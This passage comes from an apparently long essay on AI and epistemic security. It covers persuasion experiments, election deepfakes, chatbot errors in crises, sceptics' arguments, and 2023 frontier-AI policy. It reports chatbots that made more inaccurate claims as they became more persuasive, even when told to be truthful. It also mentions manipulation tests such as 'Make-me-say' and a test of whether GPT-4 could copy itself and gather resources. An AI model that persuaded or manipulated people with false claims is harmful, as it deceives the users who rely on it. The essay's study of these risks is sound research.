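The accumulative hypothesis also needs more evidence. It requires several systems to weaken at once, their failures to make each other worse, and every attempt at recovery to fail. Kasirzadeh leaves the values of the critical thresholds for other work to determine. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step from an initial failure to a permanent disaster needs its own argument, because evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. For example, someone who shows that AI has reduced trust in newspapers has supported an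 early step but still has to explain nearly all the others.

### Who needs to agree?

Some large threats can be dealt with without many people acting together. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. An agency deflecting a dangerous asteroid would need accurate measurements and a rocket, but not the agreement of most of the public.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers kept their discovery of Soviet missiles secret for almost a week while they decided what to do. Public agreement mattered much less than what this small group knew. They did not know that Soviet forces on the island already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which could have made an American invasion disastrous.

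These cases narrow the premise about collective action but do not refute it. Containing a pandemic or cutting greenhouse gas emissions depends on the behaviour of millions of people. Even when only a dozen people decide, they need reliable information, and a propaganda campaign or a faulty AI summary could mislead them too. A defender of the argument should therefore specify who has to act in each crisis and what they need to know.

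### Societies have survived worse information

European society survived the Black Death and eventually recovered, although hardly anyone understood how the plague spread. In 1348 the medical faculty of the University of Paris attributed it to a conjunction of planets three years earlier. Elsewhere, mobs murdered Jews whom they accused of poisoning wells. Today's public seems well informed by comparison, even when it argues about vaccines on social media.

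The medieval plague killed at least a third of Europe's population by most estimates, and Avin and colleagues count it as a global catastrophe. Humanity's survival is a low standard if the aim is to prevent losses of that size. Better knowledge could also save more people today than it could then, because there are now effective vaccines that people might otherwise reject, and mistakes could destroy more, because there are now nuclear weapons. Surviving past disasters also proves little about existential ones, which by definition have never happened to humanity.

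The Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo is a harder case for the argument. Despite widespread disbelief and the attacks on treatment centres, health workers vaccinated about 300,000 people, and the authorities declared the outbreak over in June 2020, after more than 2,200 deaths. Disbelief probably made the outbreak longer and deadlier but did not prevent containment. The response needed much less than full agreement, partly because vaccinators could concentrate on the contacts of known patients. If the disease had spread as easily as measles, they could have tolerated far fewer refusals.

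### Could people repair the damage?

Trust and knowledge can recover. Germans lived under Nazi propaganda for twelve years, and within a few decades West Germany had a free press and a stable democracy. If people can repair that much damage, the effects of misleading chatbots and fake accounts may not be permanent either.

This is a good objection to the claim that damaged public knowledge is an existential catastrophe in itself, as Lin suggested about information warfare. The objection is weaker against the claim that such damage is a risk factor, because even temporary damage can lead to catastrophe if it coincides with a crisis. If a grave threat has a 1% chance of arriving each year, the chance that at least one arrives is about 10% during ten years of damaged public knowledge and about 40% during fifty. Quick repair would therefore remove much of the danger.

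Recovery may also be slow or depend on outside help. West Germany rebuilt its institutions under foreign occupation, but if the damage were worldwide, there would be no undamaged country to help. Richardson's account of colonial medicine in Africa suggests that distrust can last for generations.

Lost expertise might be harder to restore than trust. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), which draws on a paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, gives the example of investors, who need general knowledge about shares and bonds as well as knowledge of their own circumstances. They usually learn both together, and in doing so add to the knowledge that everyone shares. If AI systems gave them good enough advice without their having to learn, this shared knowledge might shrink, which the economists call "knowledge collapse". Later generations could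 then have few people left to teach them. This could cause lasting harm, but libraries, universities and AI systems themselves could preserve what people stopped learning.

### Almost anything can be a risk factor

Poverty, corruption and bad schools also make societies less able to handle a crisis. If every such problem counts as an existential risk factor, the label does little to help people decide what to work on. Dafoe wrote that a broad view of AI risk makes setting priorities both harder and more important, and that researchers should not blindly fund every problem in social science.

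One reply is that risk factors differ in size and can be ranked. Doctors could measure the risk from smoking by comparing lung cancer rates in smokers and non-smokers, but researchers can't compare rates of existential catastrophe in well-informed and badly informed civilisations, so they have to reason from smaller crises or ask experts.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that risks in their own areas of expertise would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new AI safeguards. On average, they gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of doing so, and it ranked fifth of 24 risks by expected severity. When all the experts chose the three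 risks that worried them most, 21.6% included the loss of a shared reality, the same share that included dangerous AI capabilities.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, partly because the experts could call a harm catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion, as Hurricane Katrina did in 2005. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The panel also gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with practical safeguards. The survey shows that many specialists take the problem seriously, but not that damaged public knowledge contributes more to the danger than, say, inequality. With safeguards in place, the panel gave inequality a higher chance of catastrophe than false information.

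### Is the field already crowded?

People who want to reduce catastrophic risk often prefer problems that few others work on, because an extra researcher can make more difference there. By this standard, epistemic security looks unpromising. Journalists, psychologists, teachers and social media companies were already trying to improve public information, for reasons that don't depend on existential risk. *Epistemic Governance in the Context of Crisis* (Jalonen, 2024) studies, from a public administration perspective, how people come to understand a crisis when they have both too little information and too much. GFMD recommends media literacy, independent audits of platforms and emergency messages that officials have tested in advance.

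SERI's organisers argue for investing in epistemic security as a "fix all" strategy, because it would make humanity more resilient to any calamity. Yang and Sandberg (2022), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, make a related case for helping groups to think and solve problems together. But such broad benefits would not show that the work is neglected, because they would also give many governments and charities reasons to pay for it.

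A better reply is that few of these people study the connection with catastrophe. A charity that supports local newspapers has little reason to ask how much agreement a country would need during an engineered pandemic. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a 2026 position paper, argues that existing AI risk frameworks are not designed to capture how AI can disrupt the capacity of democratic institutions. This gap may be closing, since *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) has 30 authors, including Seger, Kasirzadeh and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Concern about catastrophe is therefore a weak reason to fund additional general fact-checking, but a better reason to fund research on what particular crises would require.

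### The least certain premise

According to CSER, Seger's research aims to determine whether epistemic threats create or worsen routes to existential risk. The most uncertain premise is that people need sufficiently accurate and shared beliefs, because nobody knows how accurate or widely shared those beliefs must be in most crises that could threaten humanity. In eastern Congo, health workers contained Ebola even though a large minority of people there denied that it existed. A more contagious disease might require nearly everyone to cooperate, and the outcome of a nuclear crisis might depend on a dozen officials.

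The effect of AI on belief is also uncertain, but researchers can study it with experiments and surveys. Their results will be hard to interpret until somebody has estimated how many people must heed a warning in a crisis. If chatbots reduced the share of people who would follow a true warning from 80% to 75%, the change would be disastrous in a crisis where 78% had to follow it and would matter much less where 50% was enough.

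## What has the evidence since shown about AI and public belief?

Large experiments give a fairly good answer to whether chatbots can change individual minds. A chatbot that can do so may still have no effect on an election, and researchers who have counted AI fakes in many elections can rarely tell whether the fakes changed a result. The public can also slowly get worse at telling true from false while elections go undisturbed, and nobody has a good measure of that ability across a whole society.

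### Changing individual minds

The best-known early experiment used AI to reduce false belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that answered them with evidence over three rounds. A control group talked to the model about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, even among people who had held it firmly, and the effect was still there two months later.

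The study has since needed a correction. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put extra rows into the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original abstract. Their estimate is still about 20%. The two-month follow-up covered only the smaller of their two experiments, so the evidence that the effect persists comes from fewer people. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two experiments of their own, which is better support than a reanalysis of the old data.

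AI that can talk people out of false beliefs can presumably change their other opinions too. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this on political opinions in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated a statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models that argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions almost 12 points compared with a control group. Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI, so studies of written AI propaganda probably understate how persuasive chatbots can be.

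Bigger models and personal tailoring mattered less than many people had feared. Models trained with ten times the computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive, and giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

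Training a system specifically to persuade made a bigger difference. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most convincing, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. A group with little money could therefore run a fairly persuasive system.

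The instruction that made models most persuasive was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, rather than to tell stories or appeal to moral values. But the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This may be because a model asked for more and more facts runs out of true ones that support its case.

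In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), participants talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the American presidential election of 2024, the Canadian federal election of 2025 or the Polish presidential election of 2025. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Trump had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. These effects are larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements.

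Arguments based on facts and policy again worked better than arguments about personality, and again some of the claims were untrue. In all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". If so, an operator's instruction to be truthful would not be enough to keep a persuasive system accurate.

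### AI against skilled people

These results did not show whether a good human persuader could do as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with an AI model or a human, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

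The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points, more than any of the human groups. Random members of the public moved their partners' opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best tenth from a tournament of 1,154 lay persuaders by 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

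The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They became slightly more persuasive, though the gain could have been due to chance, and the AI still beat them by about 4 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, with about 55 words per message and a delay of about a minute and a half. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second.

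The likely reason is that the unrestricted AI made more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

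This result is more worrying for epistemic security than the size of the effect, because it concerns people's ability to assess what they hear. It is also less certain, because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to hear true or false claims, so the comparison could reflect other differences between the models and people involved. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

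The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to an AI model or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Giving up some of a pound is much easier than leaving home before a flood, so the result is little evidence of whether AI can persuade people to make sacrifices of that size.

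### How long the effects last

The experiments used different scales and waiting times, but most of the political effects faded.

| Experiment | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by about 20% | An effect after two months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Up to about 12 points | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
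| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | About 4 points in the US, 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third after more than a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | About 13 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

In the long follow-up in September 2026, 2,782 of the participants in the policy experiments rated their opinions again. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

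How reassuring this fading is depends on how soon people act. A voter who talks to a chatbot in June may have mostly returned to their old view by November. A depositor deciding whether to empty their account, or a household with an hour to evacuate, will act before the effect has had time to fade. The experiments are therefore more reassuring about slow political arguments than about emergencies, which none of them tested.

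### Outside the experiment

Participants were paid, and in the 2026 policy experiments the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which is a long time for a stranger to hold a voter's attention. People who would never agree to such a conversation might react differently. The human persuaders were also strangers to their partners, whereas people often discuss politics or vaccines with friends and doctors they already trust.

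Reach also matters, because a less persuasive message can change more minds if far more people hear it. Suppose a chatbot convinces 12 of every 100 people it talks to but reaches only 1% of voters. Among 10,000 voters, it changes 12 minds. A rumour that convinces one listener in 100 but reaches half of those voters changes 50.

A chatbot is also less persuasive to people who think it is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues changed their minds even though they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. If parties teach their supporters to see a chatbot as an opponent, those supporters may be less likely to believe its falsehoods but also less likely to accept its corrections.

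### Elections

In May 2024, before the British general election, the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) reported signs of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. It later confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British campaign and 11 during the European elections, according to Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* reports that CETaS found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes in the American campaign.

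In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told the British parliament in January 2025 that the centre had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. He gave two reasons. Misleading AI content was much rarer than other misleading content, such as false statements by politicians and influencers. The people who consumed deepfakes also often already agreed with them, so the fakes deepened divisions but won over few undecided voters.

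This is good evidence against the predictions that AI would overwhelm the 2024 elections, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect. A count of viral fakes misses what people share in private groups or hear from a chatbot, and researchers can't compare an election with the same election without AI. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence* notes that there is no agreed framework for measuring the effects of foreign influence campaigns, whether or not they use AI. A small effect in a close local contest could easily go unnoticed.

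Stockwell also describes harm that a count of changed votes would not include. Some voters were unsure whether the election material they saw was real. One real candidate received online abuse and was rumoured not to exist because his profile picture looked AI-edited. Pornographic deepfakes depicted female politicians, which could discourage women from standing. AI was also useful to fact-checkers, who used it to decide which of the candidates' claims to check first.

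In November 2025, CETaS described other uses of AI in later elections, including financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout and efforts to corrupt the data that chatbots draw on. Its earlier counts of viral fakes would not capture corrupted chatbot answers well, because each user sees them separately.

AI's role is hard to isolate, as Romania's 2024 presidential election shows. In December 2024 the constitutional court annulled the first round after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had come first. The campaign relied on paid influencers and networks of accounts, and TikTok's ranking algorithm may have helped it. Nobody has shown how many votes the campaign changed, or how many of those changes depended on AI.

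### A crisis in Southport

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, social media users were claiming that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat, and giving him an invented name. He was in fact born in Cardiff. A crowd attacked a mosque in Southport the next day, and riots followed in other towns. The police could not at first publish the attacker's name because of his age, and a judge only allowed its release on 1 August.

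Generative AI had a small part in this. One account on X posted an AI-generated image of bearded men with knives behind a crying child, and it drew hundreds of thousands of views. But the false name and the asylum story were plain text that anyone could have made up quickly. The platforms' software probably mattered more, since features on X and TikTok suggested the invented name to users who had not searched for it. Nobody can say how many rioters would have stayed at home without the rumour, because many were already angry about immigration.

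The false story also had little competition, because people urgently wanted to know who the attacker was and for three days official sources could not fully tell them. Removing the AI image would not have given them that information. Telling the public earlier that the suspect had been born in Britain might have done more, and would have required no technology.

By the end of 2025 people were also asking chatbots about attacks as they happened. After gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney that December, Grok, the chatbot built into X, gave some users the wrong name for the bystander who had disarmed one of the gunmen. It had apparently taken the name from a fake news site, and it later corrected itself. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports a warning from CETaS that people increasingly use AI tools to spread disinformation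 after terror attacks and other crises. The Bondi error is a somewhat different problem, because a chatbot can give a false answer to an honest question even when no propagandist has targeted the user.

### Can the public still tell true from false?

Surveys that have run long enough to show a trend mostly measure trust. In the Reuters Institute's annual survey of more than 40 countries, 40% of people said in 2023 that they trusted most news most of the time, and the figure was the same in 2024 and 2025. There was therefore no general collapse of trust in news in the first years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

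The viper hoax in Santa Ana showed, though, that trust is a poor measure of what we want to know. A national average cannot show whether people trust reliable sources more than unreliable ones.

In *Don't Panic Yet*, the communication researchers Simon and Altay (2025) cite an analysis of tests that asked people to sort true news from false. It combined results from more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, people were very good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. Simon and Altay take this as evidence that people are not gullible. But the same scepticism is a concern in emergencies, when people may not believe accurate warnings. Because the analysis combines tests from different times and places, it cannot show whether people are getting better or worse at telling true news from false.

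Few people said they used AI for news, though the share rose from 5% in a six-country survey in 2024 to 7% in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey. Those figures are more than a year old, and they probably miss people who read an AI summary at the top of a search page without thinking of it as AI.

Those users often get faulty answers. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. About a fifth contained major inaccuracies, such as outdated information, and nearly a third had serious problems with their sources.

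The journalists counted a missing or misleading source as a problem even if the facts were right, so the 45% may include answers that were factually correct. The test used the free versions of the assistants from mid-2025, and current models may do better. Whether a chatbot leaves people better or worse informed also depends on what they would otherwise have read, which the test did not measure. A chatbot may inform them less well than a careful newspaper but better than an anonymous social media account.

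Nobody can yet say whether AI has lowered a society's general ability to tell true from false. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar groups of people over several years, ask them to judge new true and false reports each time, and record how much each person relied on AI. They would also have to test whether people act on a genuine warning.

### The sceptics' case

Simon, Altay and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in 2023, before the big election year, that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. Simon and Altay's later paper restates the case at length. They accept that AI makes falsehoods easier to produce, but argue that the difficulty of producing them never limited their influence. The internet already held more false stories than anyone could read, and most of them went unnoticed. They therefore expect additional falsehoods to change little unless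 people want more than they can currently find.

Most people see little false and inflammatory content online. Exposure is concentrated among a small group who are strongly motivated to look for it. People with unfavourable views of vaccines, for example, are much more likely to visit websites that attack vaccines. These readers may share a story because it supports their side or would be interesting if true, without firmly believing it. On this view, a fact-checker who removes one false story achieves little, because its readers will find another that serves the same purpose.

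Better fakes would not help forgers much. People who want to believe a story will usually accept a photograph with the wrong caption or a slowed-down video, and those who don't will look at who published it. A blurred phone video that the BBC has verified is more credible than a perfect one from an unknown account, and AI cannot easily give that account the BBC's reputation. News organisations also have a strong reason not to mislead their audiences with AI, since a rival could expose them.

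Simon and Altay add that persuading large numbers of people is hard by any method. They cite a review of 40 field experiments in American general elections that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on voters' choices at zero. In another study, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, and the effects on turnout were very small. Party loyalty, income and personal experience shape a vote much more than a single message. The Russian posts of 2016 likewise did not measurably change opinions.

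The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote reaches a similar conclusion about deepfakes by a different argument. In a 2023 article on what he calls the "epistemic apocalypse", he points out that people have manipulated photographs since photography began. Recordings have been useful evidence anyway, because social norms govern who makes them and how others check them, and people can punish those who break the norms. He does not deny that deepfakes can do harm, but he thinks the underlying problem is how a society organises its ways of knowing things, and that searching for better detection software distracts from it.

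That last point is close to the view of the Cambridge researchers, who also warned against separate technical fixes. Simon and Altay worry about a different distraction, arguing that alarm about AI draws attention away from officials who keep citizens from voting and politicians who lie without technical help. Alarm can also do damage by itself, and Stockwell's candidate with the suspicious photograph is a small example.

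### How well does the case fit current systems?

Much of this evidence comes from advertisements, short messages and models current in 2024 or earlier, but some of it has held up well. The 2025 experiments confirmed that personal tailoring adds little, and no later study described here that counted AI fakes in an election has found a decisive effect.

Later evidence counts against other parts of Simon and Altay's argument. They wrote that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, but the models of 2026 were clearly more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. They also thought that models might persuade best when arguing for something true, since the chatbot in the 2024 conspiracy study did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally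 associated with persuasion. They also cite a 2026 preprint by Costello and others, which reports that language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

The sceptics were right that false content has to compete for attention, and their argument is still strong against fake posts and unsolicited messages. It is weaker against chatbots, because people who ask a chatbot a question are already paying attention to it. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and users of X ask an AI to settle public arguments. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations also reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

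Most of those assistants are not instructed to persuade anyone, so the experiments probably overstate the effect of an ordinary conversation. Simon and Altay doubt that one wrong answer from a chatbot will do more harm than a mistaken remark from a friend. That is reasonable for an isolated error, but a friend's mistake usually reaches only a few people, while a popular assistant could give thousands the same wrong evacuation route within an hour.

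The argument from demand is also weakest in emergencies. In ordinary times people can wait for a newspaper they trust, but in Southport many people wanted an answer that no reliable source could yet provide. Simon and Altay concede that AI content could have more influence where little other information is available. They write about elections in democracies and do not claim to cover the first hours of a crisis.

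Neither side knows what happens when someone consults the same assistant hundreds of times. The experiments measured the effect of one or a few conversations, with people who mostly had no history with the system. An effect that fades within months might matter little if the conversation is never repeated. With repeated conversations, it could add up if the assistant favours the same views every week, or stop growing once the user has heard its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions future work should test.

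## Why did the subject lose ground when policy turned to frontier models?

Most of the large experiments on AI persuasion came out after governments had chosen which AI risks to deal with first. They made that choice in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and concentrated on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. The main policy documents of that year mention disinformation, but they focus more on weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. Several people who had worked on epistemic security or structural risk helped to write two of these documents, so outsiders were not solely responsible for the change in priorities.

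### Did the work shrink?

Nobody appears to have counted the papers, projects or grants on epistemic security at CSER, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) or among their funders, either for 2019 to 2021 or for 2022 to 2024. An accurate count would be hard because much of the relevant work does not use the term. Relevant work might include an article about deepfakes, or one about how companies should release their models if it discussed propaganda.

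A subject can also lose ground while people do more work on it. Suppose a research centre published 20 papers on AI policy in 2020, including 4 about public knowledge, and 60 in 2023, including 6 about public knowledge. The subject's share would have halved, from 20% to 10%.

The field around epistemic security was growing. CSER had about 28 people by early 2022, roughly three times as many as five years earlier. Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founding director, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that GovAI had produced significantly more great work after he left in 2021. He is not a neutral judge, but if he is right, epistemic security could have kept all its researchers and still become a smaller part of AI governance.

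CSER's own project seems to have wound down. CSER, the Turing Institute and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory do not appear to have published a second joint report on epistemic security by the end of 2023. But Seger kept working on the subject after she moved to GovAI. CSER describes her research there as an extension of the 2020 project and says she continued to collaborate with the centre. Her 2022 articles and her 2023 paper on the rising threshold date from this period.

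Grant records do not settle the question either. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of research on AI risk, grouped its grants under broad headings such as potential risks from advanced AI, so a general grant to GovAI could have paid for almost anything GovAI did. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, listed "epistemic institutions" as an interest in early 2022, though many of its grants in that area went to forecasting. The fund ended when FTX collapsed that November, just before policy turned to frontier models. The collapse removed a possible source of money for epistemic security, but it also removed money for other AI safety work, so it cannot explain why epistemic security lost ground to that work.

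Elsewhere, research on AI and public information was expanding. In January 2023 researchers from OpenAI, Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory published a report on how language models could aid influence operations, and the Turing Institute's security centre later studied AI in elections. Within AI safety, the subject probably received a smaller share of attention after 2022, and it clearly had a smaller place in the new policies than the direct dangers of models. It is unknown whether the total amount of work on it fell.

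### The frontier papers of 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) proposed that developers test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities during training, before release and afterwards. If the results were bad enough, a developer would delay the model or stop training it. The paper used "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or severe disruption to the social and political order. One of its examples of such disruption was "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse".

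Three of the nine dangerous capabilities listed in "Model evaluation for extreme risks" bear on epistemic security: deception, persuasion and manipulation, and the political skill needed to gain influence among many actors. Google DeepMind was already developing a test of manipulation called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

But Shevlane and colleagues set structural risks aside. They call these risks important, citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article, and explain that testing a model reveals less about them because they depend so heavily on factors outside the model. The proposal therefore treats the erosion of public debate as an extreme harm if someone causes it by misusing a persuasive model, or if the model manipulates people on its own account. It doesn't cover the same erosion when thousands of publishers cause it by using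 ordinary models to compete for attention.

Suppose people in two countries use the same chatbot, which sometimes invents news. In one country a trusted broadcaster quickly corrects the errors, while in the other people trust no broadcaster and the errors spread. The chatbot is much more dangerous in the second country, but it would get the same score on a test in both. Shevlane and colleagues recognised this kind of limitation in testing, and warned that civilisation might be less resilient to powerful AI than people expected.

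Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out how governments might regulate such models. They wanted safety standards, a way for regulators to see what developers were doing, and a means of enforcing the standards, possibly through licences. Their examples of dangerous capabilities begin with helping a non-expert to make biological or chemical weapons. Next comes producing and spreading "highly persuasive, individually tailored" disinformation with little instruction from the user. (Later experiments found that tailoring adds little to persuasion, so they may have been worrying about the wrong feature.)

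Anderljung and colleagues also leave out much of what the Cambridge researchers had studied. They consider severe harm to public safety from misuse or accident, and only from general-purpose models. They mention systems that recommend internet videos as an example of something narrower, so the ranking programs central to the 2020 account of the attention economy would not have needed a licence.

Anderljung and colleagues also explain why propaganda is hard to prevent by controlling a model. A model that can write a company's internal messages can also write disinformation, and whether a use is harmful may depend entirely on context that developers cannot see. Copies of a model can also spread beyond its developer's control. Nvidia openly released StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces, in February 2019, and later that year investigators found fake social media accounts using its faces.

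The paper proposing rules for frontier models said that they should be only one part of a broader set of policies, and that the risks of current systems needed urgent attention. Blaming the paper for ignoring the rest of the problem does not explain why others didn't act on its call for broader policies.

### What the Bletchley summit set aside

The British government made a more explicit choice when it held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to its guide to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the organisers focused on two risks from frontier AI: misuse, such as help with biological attacks or cyberattacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. They named misinformation among the wider societal risks, which they considered "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own policies. They said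 they did not mean to minimise these risks but wanted to avoid duplicating other work.

The government was aware of the problem. Its discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, puts "degradation of the information environment" first among the societal harms it describes. The paper discusses information overload and the competition for attention much like the 2020 Cambridge report, but adds that models invent facts, which users may pass on by mistake. It also says that AI answers in search engines may take readers and income from the news organisations that correct falsehoods, a mechanism that became more important later.

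The paper called the risk significant and gave worsening public health crises as one example, but the government said the paper did not represent its policy. Most of the 2020 diagnosis therefore appeared in the background reading for a summit that focused on something else.

The summit's participants brought the subject back into the discussion. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union expressed special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and cases where frontier AI "may amplify risks such as disinformation". The roundtable group on the integration of AI into society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, went much further. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023*, it described the societal risks of frontier AI as an existential threat to democracy and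 human rights, among other things. The UK government also reported that the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired a session on the second day that covered disinformation and deepfakes in elections.

The summit's outcomes were less balanced than its discussions. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that countries and companies agreed on a plan for governments to help test the next generation of models before release. Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute. Several participants "raised the prospect" of election interference and the need to reduce the risk, but the summary records no comparable plan for this. The institute's remit included misinformation, since the government wanted it to explore everything from social harms to loss of control. It was therefore allowed to study public knowledge, but its main tool was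 testing models.

### Whom could a regulator hold responsible?

A government can regulate a frontier model by licensing the company that releases it, but it has no such company to hold responsible for a general decline in trust. Dafoe described harms of this kind in 2020. His example was the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, fast-moving offensive warfare and climate change without any one person or group being clearly at fault. He observed that such effects may be diffuse, uncertain and slow to appear, and that existing institutions often cannot manage them well.

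This explanation of the choices made in 2023 is an inference. Shevlane and colleagues left out structural risks for a different reason, that testing a model reveals less about them. The British government's stated reason was that others were already dealing with misinformation, not that it couldn't find anyone to regulate.

Governments also regulate some diffuse harms fairly well. No single car causes a city's smog, but a government can limit the exhaust from every new car and check whether the air improves. The companies that run the largest social media platforms are as easy to identify as those that build frontier models. Several of the Cambridge recommendations, such as expert networks and the mapping of weak points, don't require a culprit. The lack of a responsible party therefore helps explain why epistemic security fitted badly into rules for models, but not why governments did so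 little about it by other means.

### The missing measure

Limits on exhaust work partly because instruments can measure the air, but epistemic security had no accepted measure in 2023 and still has none. The British discussion paper cited a finding by Ofcom, the communications regulator, that 30% of British adults who go online are unsure whether information is true or do not consider it. The figure is useful, but a minister could not tell from it whether those adults would recognise a genuine flood warning, or whether AI had made them less likely to.

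A developer could at least get a number by testing its model. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, for instance, an outside group tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. Schaake's roundtable noticed the gap and asked for evaluations that include "societal metrics" and consider how people use AI in practice. This request is good evidence that participants saw a problem with measurement, but weaker evidence that the problem caused governments to look elsewhere, since nobody at the summit is on record as giving that reason.

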